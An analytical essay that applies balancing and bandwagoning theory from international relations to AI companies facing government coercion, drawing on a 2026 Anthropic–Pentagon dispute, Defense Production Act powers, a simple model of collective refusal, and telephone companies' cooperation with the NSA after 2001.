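# Balancing and bandwagoning: how AI companies respond to government coercion

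## Balancing and bandwagoning in international relations theory

In international relations theory, balancing and bandwagoning are two ways a state can respond to a power that threatens it. A state balances when it opposes that power, either by building up its own strength or by joining others against it. It bandwagons when it sides with that power, out of fear or in the hope of gain. Companies can face a similar choice. Suppose a government department uses an AI company's model and tells the company to drop a restriction on that use or face a penalty. The company can refuse and seek help from courts, customers or competitors. It can also give in to avoid the penalty, or accept the government's terms mainly because it wants the business. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, or Pentagon)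 had a dispute of roughly this kind in 2026.

Political scientists developed the theory for states, and they still disagree about which response is more common. If threatened states usually bandwagon, coercion works and each success makes the next one easier, but if they usually balance, coercion creates opponents. American officials in the Cold War mostly expected bandwagoning. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, recounts how Dean Acheson warned the US cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell into the Russian orbit, Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of western Europe would feel the effects. Scholars have traditionally expected balancing, and Kenneth Waltz recast their older balance-of-power theory in the form that Walt and Schweller later debated.

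### From power to threat

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) starts from anarchy, meaning no authority stands above states to protect them. Each state must therefore look after its own survival, which comes before every other goal, and power is useful only as a means to it. Waltz concluded that secondary states, when free to choose, "flock to the weaker side", because the stronger side threatens them. On the weaker side they are safer and their partners value them more, provided the coalition can gather enough strength to deter or resist an attack. Later summaries often omit this condition. Balancing here means joining the weaker coalition, and bandwagoning means joining the stronger one.

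Stephen Walt, a former student of Waltz, thought this theory was nearly right, but that if states simply joined the weaker side, the largest alliances of the twentieth century would be hard to explain. *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988), his article on the subject, reports that Britain, France and Russia controlled 27.9% of world industrial production in the First World War, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. The United States then joined the side that was already ahead, and even after Russia had left the war, the coalition's share was 51.7%. In the Second World War, the combined defense spending of the United States, Britain and Russia was roughly 4.5 times Germany's. The pattern continued after the war. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, and by the late 1980s the United States and its allies led the Soviet bloc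 by more than 3 to 1 in national product.

Walt's explanation was that states respond to threat, of which power is only one part. *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), his book on the subject, names four components:

- **Aggregate power**: the total resources a state can draw on.
- **Geographic proximity**: a near neighbor can do more harm than a distant state of the same size.
- **Offensive capability**: forces suited to attacking others, as opposed to defending territory.
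- **Perceived aggressive intentions**: what other states believe the power means to do.

Walt gave the four components no fixed weights and conceded that a balance of threats, like the balance of power, would be hard to measure. The Cold War shows how the components combine, as Slantchev (2001) explains in *The Origins of Alliances*, a review of Walt's book. The Soviet Union bordered many of the states that worried about it, its military doctrine called for offensive weapons, and its ideology supported world revolution. The United States was richer, but two oceans separated it from most of the states choosing sides. On Walt's account, it therefore attracted allies despite its power. The fourth component is the biggest departure from Waltz because it depends on perception. Stuenkel (2013), in *Book review*, credits Walt with bringing perceptions and intentions into a theory that had relied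 on material capabilities.

Walt's theory also changed the definitions. He defined balancing as "allying with others against the prevailing threat" and bandwagoning as "alignment with the source of danger". He later explained that a weaker state that bandwagons makes lopsided concessions, accepts a subordinate role and shows that it will support or tolerate illegitimate acts by the dominant ally.

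### When threatened states balance

Walt expected threatened states to balance under three conditions. First, the state must be strong enough for its choice to affect the outcome. A very weak state adds little to a defensive coalition and can still anger the threatening power, so it has reason to give in. Second, allies must be available. Without them resistance may be hopeless, although a state that is too confident in its allies may leave them to resist alone. Third, the outcome must still be open. States balance in peacetime to deter an aggressor and early in a war to defeat one, but once the winner is obvious they tend to join it. Walt claimed only that the absence of any one of these conditions may make bandwagoning somewhat more likely.

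According to Walt's chapter on explaining alliances, summarized in *Literature Review* (2011), a state that others regard as unalterably aggressive should provoke balancing. Giving in makes sense only if it gains something, and conceding to a power that will keep pressing regardless gains nothing. Walt's evidence on bandwagoning supports this, since the states that bandwagoned did so hoping that the threatening power would moderate its aims.

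Iran's government acted on that hope in 1946 and then gave it up, in a case Walt examined in the 1988 article. Soviet troops had stayed in northern Iran after the war, and separatist republics had formed there. Prime Minister Qavam first tried conciliation. He agreed to an oil deal with Moscow, negotiated with the separatists, and in August invited three members of the Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet communist party, into his cabinet. By September, according to the American ambassador, he had concluded that conciliation had not worked. In October the Shah ordered the Tudeh ministers out, and the government then planned to recover Azerbaijan, the larger separatist region.

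Iran did this with little outside support. In early October Acheson, then undersecretary of state, told the American ambassador that the Iranian government was mainly responsible for Iran's independence. The United States announced a sale of several million dollars' worth of military equipment only on October 28, after the Shah's order. Walt acknowledges that several histories say the ambassador's private encouragement played a crucial part in the decision, so Iran was not entirely alone. But it does not seem to have needed a firm promise of help.

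Walt's broadest evidence is a survey of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. He found that external threats were the most frequent cause of alliances and that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. Regional states mostly reacted to their neighbors and ignored the contest between the superpowers. For example, Iraq sought regional leadership in 1955 through the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed treaty, but by the end of 1956 Syria, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Yemen had aligned with Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt instead. Nasser's success then made Egypt look more dangerous than Iraq, and in 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan left him and formed a counter-alliance with Iraq. Jordan's earlier move into the Egyptian camp looks more like bandwagoning from fear. According to Slantchev's review, Nasser used nationalist feeling to intimidate a vulnerable country, which fits Walt's expectation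 that weak states are more likely to bandwagon.

Walt also tested whether economic and military aid wins allies, and found that by itself it had relatively little effect. He argued that a patron gains real leverage when it has a monopoly on something the client needs, but Middle Eastern clients could usually turn to the other superpower.

His account of small states has a serious alternative. Reiter tested balance-of-threat theory against a theory of learning, using the alliance choices of small powers in the twentieth century, and found that a small power's experience in the previous world war explained its later choices very well. Governments seem to have drawn simple lessons from whether an alliance had gone well or badly for them. If so, some of what looks like a response to a present threat reflects experience of an earlier one.

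### Schweller's objection

Randall Schweller accepted most of Walt's evidence but disputed what it showed. He began with ordinary English, in which people climb on a bandwagon because it is winning, some reluctantly but many eagerly. Walt's definition, aligning with the source of danger, covers only the reluctant ones, and Schweller thought the existing word for their behavior was capitulation, or yielding to a dominant force. Waltz's older definition, joining the stronger coalition, covered both groups.

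Walt listed two reasons a state might bandwagon. It may hope to divert an attack by appeasing the attacker, or it may want a share of the spoils. The second reason does not require a threat. When Italy declared war on France in 1940, security from Germany was not its main concern, and Stalin's eagerness to fight Japan in 1945 owed more to the prospect of easy gains than to fear of Japan or the United States. Yet Walt defined both balancing and bandwagoning as responses to threat, so his theory excludes bandwagoning for profit even though he had noticed it.

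From this follows the objection to Walt's choice of cases. Every state in his regional surveys faced a significant external threat. Walt held that condition constant and asked what the states did next. By his own definitions, a state that perceives no such threat can neither balance nor bandwagon, so the states that align for gain never enter the count. Schweller compared the situation to a house on fire, borrowing the image from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers: nearly everyone inside runs for the exit, which reveals little about what people prefer when nothing is burning. A harder test for the balancing claim would be a state that no aggressor directly menaces and that balances anyway, for the sake of its long-term security. Walt, in Schweller's view, had written a theory of how states respond to threats and presented it as a theory of alliances. (The same problem arises for any study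 that picks its companies from among those a government has threatened.)

Schweller traced the omission to an assumption that all states care most about keeping what they have. His alternative lets that vary. Let *x* be the cost a state will pay to gain things it wants, and *y* the cost it will pay to defend what it already holds. The state's interest is then

*n* = *x* − *y*

A state is satisfied with the existing order when *n* is negative and wants to revise it when *n* is positive. Schweller named four types of state along this scale. Lions will sacrifice a great deal to defend their position but little to extend it, so they balance, or let another state do so if they can. Lambs will sacrifice little for either purpose, so they fall near zero, and they tend to appease threats, follow the apparent winner or keep their distance. Jackals will sacrifice a lot to defend their possessions and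 even more to add to them, but they avoid risk and follow a stronger power for a share of its gains. Wolves value what they covet far more than what they have, and they lead bandwagons rather than join them.

Jackals usually choose "jackal" bandwagoning, which a stronger power can encourage with rewards, as Nazi Germany did with Hungary. After the Munich agreement of September 1938, a German-Italian court of arbitration pressed Czechoslovakia into giving Hungary a broad strip of territory. Hungary joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against communism, in February 1939. When Germany broke up the rest of Czechoslovakia in March, Hitler let Hungary take the remainder of Ruthenia, and in April Hungary left the League of Nations. Each side got something it wanted, and Schweller's account includes no German threat against Hungary.

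"Piling on" happens when the result of a war is already clear. States join the victor to claim a share of the spoils or to avoid punishment for having stayed out. Turkey wanted to remain neutral in the Second World War, but the Allies decided that only countries at war with the Axis by the start of March 1945 could attend the founding conference of the United Nations. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan on February 23. This example does not quite fit Schweller's own distinction, since he describes the Allies as coercing Turkey and defines involuntary support as capitulation. Real cases often mix the motives, and Turkey's declaration can be read as either piling on or capitulation.

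Schweller argued that rewards are the most effective way to gain followers, while force often backfires because an unwilling partner will leave at the first chance. Napoleon attracted middle-sized German states by enlarging them at their neighbors' expense, but he then attacked his own allies and neutrals, which created the coalition that defeated him. Walt's finding that aid had little effect on alignment seems to conflict with Schweller's argument. The two cases are not quite comparable, though, because a Cold War aid package that the other superpower might match is a weaker inducement than a province that only one conqueror can deliver.

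Much of Walt's theory survives, by Schweller's own account. He called it convincing as an explanation of how threatened states behave, and he noted that none of Walt's critics had surveyed alliances as extensively. His objection to Walt's choice of cases seems sound, because a sample of threatened states cannot show how often states align for gain. His claim that bandwagoning is more common than Walt and Waltz suggest has weaker support. He chose historical examples, from the Italian wars of the 1490s to the Gulf War, to illustrate the behavior, and he offers no count of his own. He also admits that "status quo" and "revisionist" are hard to pin down in practice. Without a way to measure *x* and *y* beforehand, researchers may be tempted to classify a state as a jackal based on the same behavior the label is meant to explain.

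### Responses between the two

States have options besides opposing a power or siding with it, and balancing itself takes two forms. In external balancing a state forms alliances, and in internal balancing it builds up its own capabilities. *Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato, 2015) found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided external balancing but consistently balanced internally, by arming and by copying their rivals' military advances. Counting alliances can therefore understate how much states balance, because a state that signs no treaty may still be balancing hard by internal means.

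Soft balancing means resisting a stronger power by diplomatic, legal or economic means, without a military alliance or an arms buildup. Scholars became interested in it after the Cold War, when no coalition formed against the United States despite its enormous lead. In *制衡、追随与冷战后国际政治*, a Chinese survey of the balancing debate, Wei Zongyou (2003) argued that opposition would probably be political and diplomatic, and saw signs of it in the resistance of France, Germany, Russia and China to American plans for Iraq. Soft balancing may deny a strong power approval and assistance, but it did not stop the United States from invading Iraq.

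Hedging means cooperating with the stronger party on some matters while keeping the means to resist it on others. Qavam's conduct before October 1946 fits this description, though an observer in August could reasonably have called it capitulation. He tied the oil agreement to a complete Soviet withdrawal, arguing that only a newly elected parliament could ratify it and that Iran could not hold an election while Soviet troops remained. The parliament later rejected the deal. While courting the Tudeh, he also founded his own party to oppose it at the polls.

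A state is buck-passing when it leaves another to bear the burden of resistance. It may do so to save money and lives, or because it expects to come out stronger after the others have worn each other down. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, asked why European powers did this in the 1930s but followed their allies into war almost automatically in 1914. They attribute the difference to what leaders believed about military technology. Before 1914, leaders thought attack had the advantage, so an ally could collapse quickly and each state felt it had to march at once. Before 1939, they thought defense had the advantage, so they expected heavy losses from fighting and thought they could safely wait while their allies held out alone for a while. When Hitler occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's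 occasion to take the lead. Christensen and Snyder regard both beliefs about military technology as mistaken.

Several scholars consider such evasions more common than balancing. According to Wei's survey, the historian Paul Schroeder argues that balancing has been the least common response to major conflicts since 1648. He found that states more often bandwagoned or "hid", for example by declaring neutrality, and sometimes tried to "transcend" a conflict by building an institution to settle it. Robert Powell reached a similar conclusion from a formal model in which a state can balance, bandwagon or wait. In the model, balancing is the most burdensome option and the least common. John Mearsheimer held that threatened great powers generally prefer to pass the buck. Unlike Schweller's claims, these concern states that do face a threat, so they challenge Walt's finding more directly, though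 the result depends partly on what a scholar counts as balancing.

Omnibalancing, a concept introduced by the political scientist Steven David, explains alignment by the survival of the leader rather than the state. David argued that leaders in the developing world face threats at home as well as abroad, and that a coup or rebellion may be more likely to kill them than a foreign enemy. Such a leader may align with a hostile foreign power to deal with a more dangerous enemy, particularly if the foreign power has been backing that enemy. From outside, this looks like bandwagoning. David classed Egypt's turn to the United States and Ethiopia's turn to the Soviet Union in the 1970s as omnibalancing because neither government was appeasing its main threat. Schweller thought this consistent with Walt, since the leader is still resisting the greatest danger. That danger is hard to identify, and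 the same treaty can count as surrender to a foreign power or resistance to a domestic rival, depending on which the leader feared more.

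## Applying the theory to a company and its government

Walt listed four components of threat between states, and each has a rough equivalent for a company facing a government demand. Aggregate power corresponds to the money and legal authority that officials can use. The most useful measure is probably the share of the company's revenue they can cut off. This share includes the government's own purchases, such as the agreement worth up to $200 million that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic in July 2025. It also includes sales to other firms, if officials can order those firms to stop buying.

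For a company, the equivalent of geographic proximity is jurisdiction. A government is close to a company when its courts and police can reach the company's staff, data centers and customers. The home government is nearly always the closest. A foreign government may control only one market, and the company can survive giving it up.

In this setting, a government's offensive capability is the set of powers that officials can use against a specific company at short notice. A safety rule that applies to a whole industry threatens any single firm much less than a power to blacklist or commandeer it.

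Here, perceived intentions means whether managers expect the government to make further demands. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to add a term to every AI contract allowing the government "any lawful use" of the model. One company could read that as a uniform purchasing rule and another as the first of several demands. Companies also judge the government's intentions by how it treats other companies. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that blacklisting Anthropic would signal to many other companies how far the government was willing to go.

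A demand can be a threat in this sense and still be justified, because balance-of-threat theory concerns how the company will respond, whoever is in the right. Fried sets out the government's case in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report. Terms such as "human in the loop" call for legal and political judgments that democracies normally leave to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If every vendor wrote its own restrictions, an operation might comply with one vendor's policy and violate another's. And a supplier that can suspend service in a crisis has something close to a veto over state action.

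### What a government can do to an AI company

The mildest measure is for the government to stop buying a company's products. The judge treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor as undisputed even in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which largely favored Anthropic. A supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, goes further by excluding the supplier's products from those systems. Anthropic's designation also required defense contractors to certify that they were not using Claude in their Pentagon work.

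The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, can apply to a company that would rather not sell to the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several demands that officials could make under Title I, which contains the Act's main powers of compulsion. They could ask for priority, meaning that the company would fill the government's orders for an existing product before anyone else's. Agencies do this regularly, including for software.

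They could also demand the same model without the contractual limits on its use. The government would argue that the product is the same and only the terms of sale differ. The company would answer that a model without those limits is a different product, which it doesn't offer to anyone. Rozenshtein considers the question contested, though he thinks the Act's broad language on allocating goods and services arguably favors the government.

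The most extreme demand would be that the company retrain the model to remove its refusals. That looks much more like an order for a new product, and by default the regulations let a company reject orders for products it does not supply. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a developer's training decisions as expression.

An expert interviewed for Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* pointed out that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. The threat can still work because defying an order carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for emergency relief. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth did not need to win in court, only to make the threat credible enough to change behavior.

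Congress can narrow these powers. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the president must already find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would also confine Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This may restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. Most of the DPA's powers are also temporary, though Congress has extended the law many times. In August 2026 the Research Service gave their expiry date as September 30, and a month later *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) gave it as December.

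Export licensing lets a government decide whom a company may serve. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen employees. According to Fried, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen safeguards and give officials access to future models before release. This episode was separate from the dispute over military use, but it suggests that licensing power can produce concessions quickly. Days after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI complied.

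Nationalization is the most extreme case. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading AI lab, examines it in a thought experiment that leaves aside the legal questions. A determined government could redirect chips and electricity to more compliant labs, give those labs a company's data and training methods, or delay its researchers' visas. It could also take control without seizing anything. Investigations and talk of nationalization could scare investors, leaving the company unable to raise the money to pay for computing power it has ordered. The government could then rescue the company in return for board seats. The scenario is speculative, but it explains why an investigation can be an effective threat even if it finds nothing.

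### What the company can withhold

A company has little control over a model it has already delivered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual. The company could not enforce it technically, could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and had no backdoor into the model once it was running on a national security system. Fried's worry that a supplier might switch off its product in a crisis therefore does not fit this deployment well, though it might fit a model that the government accesses through the company's servers.

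The company can still withhold its next model. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces a lab to hand over an existing system, which falls behind the best commercial ones within a quarter. Refusals trained into a model also survive a change in the contract. To remove them, officials would have to demand retraining, and the Defense Production Act gives them weaker support for that demand.

Staff are even harder to commandeer. Much of a leading lab's knowledge is in the heads of a few researchers. Many of them are already rich, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. A government can replace a chief executive, but it cannot make a researcher stay or work eighty hours a week. jhallard expects that senior safety researchers with strong convictions would leave first, but doubts that researchers' leverage will last, because every leading lab is trying to automate its own research.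 A lab run by 15 executives overseeing automated systems would look more like an ordinary defense contractor and would be easier to coerce than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers.

### Where the comparison with states fails

A company operates under its government's law, rather than in the anarchy that Waltz's theory assumes, and it can use that law against the government. Anthropic did so successfully in August 2026, when the district court ruled that the designation and the wider ban were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. A small state threatened by a great power has no comparable court.

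A company can also withdraw from a foreign market, discontinue a product or close altogether, whereas a state cannot move away from its neighbor. Leaving its home country is much harder, and the home government may still be able to restrict whom the company serves. Survival also matters less to a company than to Waltz's states. Its owners may be happy to sell it, and employees who object to its decisions can quit and start another company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

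These differences make resistance easier for a company than for a weak state, but the law offers less protection in matters of national security, partly because of secrecy. During the Second World War, the telegraph company Western Union gave US intelligence agencies copies of all international cables under a handshake agreement. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that the arrangement continued for about thirty years after the war, without any legal basis, until a Senate investigation exposed it. Before that, customers could not sue because they did not know their cables were being copied.

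In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma points out that emergency powers often require a company to obey first and argue later, and that judges hesitate to second-guess the executive branch on security. She adds that private contractors can keep evidence out of court by claiming trade secrets, so a company's involvement can make government conduct harder to review.

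Delay also matters. Anthropic waited six months after the first measures against it for the district court's ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that in April an appeals court in Washington declined to pause a designation, even though it thought the company would likely "suffer some irreparable harm". The Pentagon had issued a second designation under a different statute. In September it told the appeals court that Anthropic's victory in the district court did not affect that one, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

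The government's discretion over contracts may be the most important limit on the protection courts give a company. A court can strike down a punishment, but it will not normally order the government to keep buying. If officials let a contract lapse without giving a reason, a judge has little to examine. Officials were unusually open in Anthropic's case, and soon after the designation an analysis at Lawfare suggested that Hegseth's public statements might have doomed the government's case. A more discreet administration would be harder to beat in court. The comparison with states is therefore weakest when a demand is public and the company has time to litigate. It fits better when the demand is secret or urgent, or when the company stands to lose only future business.

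### Companies as surveillance intermediaries

American companies have most often resisted their own government over requests for customers' data. Rozenshtein's 2018 law review article describes "surveillance intermediaries", large companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook that hold people's data and whose cooperation government surveillance relies on. He argues that they have financial and ideological reasons to resist. They insist on formal procedure, give officials only what the law requires and challenge orders in court. They also design products that make surveillance harder, for example with encryption, and mobilize legislators and public opinion.

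In alliance theory's terms, encryption resembles internal balancing because the company builds up its own means of resistance, while lawsuits and lobbying are closer to soft balancing. Unusually, many of the company's allies belong to the same government it is resisting. A lawsuit brings in a judge, a public campaign may bring in Congress, and agencies responsible for trade or foreign relations may object to what the police and intelligence services want.

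Microsoft used this approach in 2016, when it sued the government for routinely attaching secrecy orders to demands for customers' data. The orders, which often had no end date, prevented Microsoft from telling customers about the demands. In October 2017 the Justice Department issued stricter guidelines, and Microsoft dropped the case. The public could not have known how often the government used such orders unless a company that received them disclosed it.

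Most requests never lead to this kind of fight. Facebook received 32,716 requests from US law enforcement in the first half of 2017 and, like Google and Twitter, produced at least some data for about 80% of them. *Cooperation or Resistance?* argues that whether such companies resist or assist varies by company and over time, so it is a mistake to ask which they generally do. When the Justice Department subpoenaed search records from several companies in the mid-2000s, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied. Google refused and eventually had to hand over only part of what the government wanted. Commentators suspected that Google wanted to repair the damage to its reputation from launching a censored search engine in China.

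Technical design also affects how a company responds. Microsoft went to court to argue that an American warrant did not cover emails on a server in Ireland. It stored data near each customer and could easily tell what was abroad. Facebook and Google constantly moved data around the world, so they would have struggled to follow the rule Microsoft wanted.

The writer Cory Doctorow doubts that people should look to such companies for protection. In an essay for The Intercept, he describes American surveillance as a partnership in which companies collect information that no agency could order people to provide, and police and intelligence agencies help defeat privacy laws that would limit the companies. He points out that the Pentagon defended AT&T in the 1950s when the Justice Department wanted to break it up. If he is right, much of what looks like submission to the state is bandwagoning for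 profit. His account explains the cooperation better than it explains the lawsuits, some of which companies pursued at considerable expense.

Rozenshtein himself wrote that "we shouldn't rely on surveillance intermediaries to cure any democratic deficits", because their views are often idiosyncratic and the market only loosely ties their conduct to what the public wants. Companies can also use the same methods against demands that most people would support. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to grow in political and economic power and to lobby against restraints on dangerous AI development.

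### Five predictions

Walt's conditions for balancing suggest four predictions about companies under threat, and Schweller's objection suggests one about their rivals.

1. **Weak companies align more than strong ones.** A company is weak if the government controls much of its revenue, if it cannot afford a long lawsuit, or if customers could easily replace it. Small firms that refuse while larger ones give in would count against this.
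2. **Companies resist more where courts or allies are available.** Allies may be customers, competitors, legislators or other agencies. Secrecy should reduce resistance, because a company cannot recruit help for a dispute it is forbidden to mention.
3. **Companies align once the outcome looks settled.** A final court ruling or a new statute should bring in even those that resisted at first.
4. **Companies resist when concessions seem to invite further demands.** A company that expects more demands after this one gains little by conceding.
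5. **Unthreatened rivals align for gain.** They should accept the government's terms quickly, in return for contracts or favor, without anyone having to threaten them.

These predictions are easy to make true by definition. If a company counts as weak because it gave in, the first prediction cannot fail, so the test has to measure weakness using facts from before the response, such as revenue and the number of competitors. The fifth prediction is similarly hard to test. A rival that has just watched the government blacklist a competitor may sign out of fear, even though no official has threatened it, and an outside observer would find that hard to distinguish from signing for profit.

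The public record also overrepresents resistance, because resistance produces lawsuits and press statements, while secret compliance may stay hidden for decades, as Western Union's did. Any set of well-known cases will probably make companies look more defiant than they are.

### Substitution and the decision to refuse

Rivals also affect the threatened company through substitution, because a rival may supply what the company withholds, so that its refusal changes little. Sharma compares the many private suppliers of immigration surveillance to the Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off. Because their systems all connect to a common platform, the government can replace any supplier that objects on moral grounds. She thinks Palantir, which runs the platform, may be the exception, but she also suspects that the government could use national security powers to stop it from leaving.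 Being hard to replace therefore gives a company more leverage, but it also gives the government more reason to compel that company.

A simple model with invented units illustrates how much substitution can matter. Suppose a company weighs the following:

- *R*, the trust it gains by resisting
- *D*, the trust it loses by complying
- *H*, the harm its refusal averts if no rival steps in
- *s*, the chance that a rival does step in
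- *B*, the reward for complying
- *L*, the punishment for resisting
- *q*, the chance that the punishment sticks

Resisting is worth *R* + (1 − *s*)*H* − *qL*, and complying is worth *B* − *D*. The company therefore resists when

*R* + *D* + (1 − *s*)*H* > *B* + *qL*

Let *R* + *D* = 60, *H* = 40, *B* = 20 and *L* = 200. A company that refuses alone can expect a rival to replace it, and the government can punish it without losing the technology. If every rival also refuses, the company is unlikely to be replaced, and the government can hardly punish them all.

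| | Company refuses alone | All rivals refuse too |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of substitution, *s* | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance punishment sticks, *q* | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Case for resisting | 60 + 0 = 60 | 60 + 36 = 96 |
| Case for complying | 20 + 100 = 120 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Decision | Comply | Resist |

The company's values are the same in both columns, and only its expectations about the other companies differ. A company does better by complying if the others comply (left-hand column) and by refusing if they refuse (right-hand column). Everyone complying and everyone refusing are therefore both stable outcomes, because no company gains by changing course alone. Companies with identical principles could all comply or all refuse, depending on what each expected the others to do.

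Suppose also that *s* and *q* fall linearly as *f*, the share of rivals refusing, rises from 0 to 1. The company then resists when 60 + 36*f* > 120 − 80*f*, or when *f* is above about 0.52. Below that point, each refuser is better off giving in, which leaves the remaining refusers more exposed, while above it each complier is better off refusing. In real industries, the decline may not be linear. A single capable rival might be able to supply everything the government wants, in which case *s* would stay close to 1 until the last capable rival refused.

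With these numbers, the risk of punishment matters more than substitution. Between the two columns, lower substitution adds 36 to the case for resisting, while the lower risk of punishment subtracts 80 from the case for complying. A lone refuser that is certain a rival will replace it would still resist if it estimated *q* to be below 0.2. Reliable courts could therefore make a company willing to refuse even when its refusal does nothing to prevent the harm.

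The government can also change the other terms. To break a united refusal with rewards alone, it would have to offer one company more than 76 instead of 20. A smaller reward may win over companies that have promised the public nothing and so have little trust to lose. A reward of 20 is enough for a rival with *R* + *D* = 10 that faces no punishment and is certain that someone else would supply the government anyway.

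A company that wants to be able to refuse alone can try to raise *D* in advance by making a public promise that would be damaging to break. In this example, the company would resist the full threat alone only if *R* + *D* exceeded 120, twice its starting value.

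## American telephone companies and the NSA after 2001

In the weeks after September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, asked American telephone companies without court orders for customers' call records and access to traffic on their networks. Each company had to answer in secret and was not officially told how its rivals had answered. Several large carriers agreed. Qwest, a Denver company with local service in 14 western states, asked for a court order or equivalent legal authorization and declined when the agency would not provide it.

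### Project SHAMROCK

The Army had made a similar request in August 1945, when it asked the telegraph companies Western Union, ITT and RCA to keep supplying copies of international cables in peacetime. According to the Senate committee that later exposed the arrangement, ITT at first refused outright. Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the copying illegal. The Army then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT gave in on much the same condition as Western Union, and RCA also joined.

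The companies still worried about prosecution because federal law restricted them from disclosing messages. In December 1947 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, assured executives that the Justice Department would protect them, but he could not bind a later administration. His successor renewed the assurance in 1949. The companies kept supplying telegrams until 1975, more than twenty years after the Truman administration left office. Nobody prosecuted them when the program, code-named SHAMROCK, came to light.

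Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a secret court to approve surveillance. Under the law, a company could help with a wiretap only if it had either a court order or a written certification, normally from the Attorney General, that no warrant was necessary and that the government had met every statutory requirement. Either document protected the company from lawsuits. A telephone company in 2001 therefore had a much clearer way to protect itself than ITT had in 1945.

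### The requests after September 11

President George W. Bush authorized the new program on October 4, 2001. It covered the content of some international communications and bulk metadata (records of who contacted whom and when). The most detailed account of the companies' role is the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *ST-09-0002 Working Draft* (2009), an internal review that leaked in 2013. It identifies the companies only by letters.

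Three carriers could give the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States. According to the draft, two of them had contacted the agency before Bush signed the authorization and asked how they could help. One offered call records, which the NSA had no authority to accept, so the agency referred it to the FBI. NSA staff began approaching all three carriers on October 8 and told them participation was voluntary. All three agreed within days. The draft's chronology is not wholly reliable, because it also says the NSA received the first telephone content from these carriers on October 6 and 7, before it says the agency approached them.

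Other companies were more cautious. One internet provider gave minimal help. Another asked for a letter from the Attorney General certifying that the program was legal and, according to the NSA's general counsel, declined to take part because it was concerned about liability. A third company wanted an opinion from outside lawyers, and the NSA dropped the request rather than let more people know about the program. Even one of the three big carriers asked in June 2003 for the Attorney General's written opinion and a directive to comply, and it received both in August. The draft mentions no penalty against any company that declined, although an agency is unlikely to report one in its own account.

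Payment probably explains little of the companies' cooperation. The NSA Office of the Inspector General put the program's total cost at about $146 million over five fiscal years, including the agency's own computers and analytic tools. Qwest alone expected revenue of more than $21 billion in 2001. Good relations with a large government customer and patriotism in the weeks after the attacks may have mattered more.

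The legal paperwork improved in stages. In July 2004 the surveillance court signed an order covering the bulk collection of internet metadata. The NSA still relied mostly on letters to obtain telephone records and the content of communications. These letters stated that the President had authorized the assistance and that the Attorney General considered it lawful. In January 2006, a month after the press exposed the program, the Attorney General sent the three carriers a certification using the terms of the wiretap statute, the only such certification the draft records. One provider still wanted a court to compel it to hand over telephone records. In May 2006 the surveillance court signed an order that gave the NSA essentially the same data as before, with more oversight.

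### What AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth did

On May 11, 2006, USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth were under contract to supply the NSA with the call records of tens of millions of Americans. BellSouth and Verizon denied it within days. According to Salon (2006), the newspaper found the denials "unexpected" because it had spoken to both companies repeatedly before publication and neither had denied taking part.

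Seven weeks later, USA Today corrected its story, saying it could not confirm that BellSouth or Verizon had contracted to supply the huge database of domestic calls it had reported. It stood by its report that the database existed, according to CBS News' *USA Today Revisits, Slightly Revises, Telephone Database Story*. Its original sources also stood by the story, but the Columbia Journalism Review reported that none of them could document a contract with either company or show that either had turned over records in bulk.

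The correction did not change the evidence against AT&T. Nineteen members of Congress confirmed that the database existed. CBS News' *USA Today Admits Error In NSA Story* reported that intelligence officials had told five members of the intelligence committees that AT&T contributed to it. AT&T neither confirmed nor denied this.

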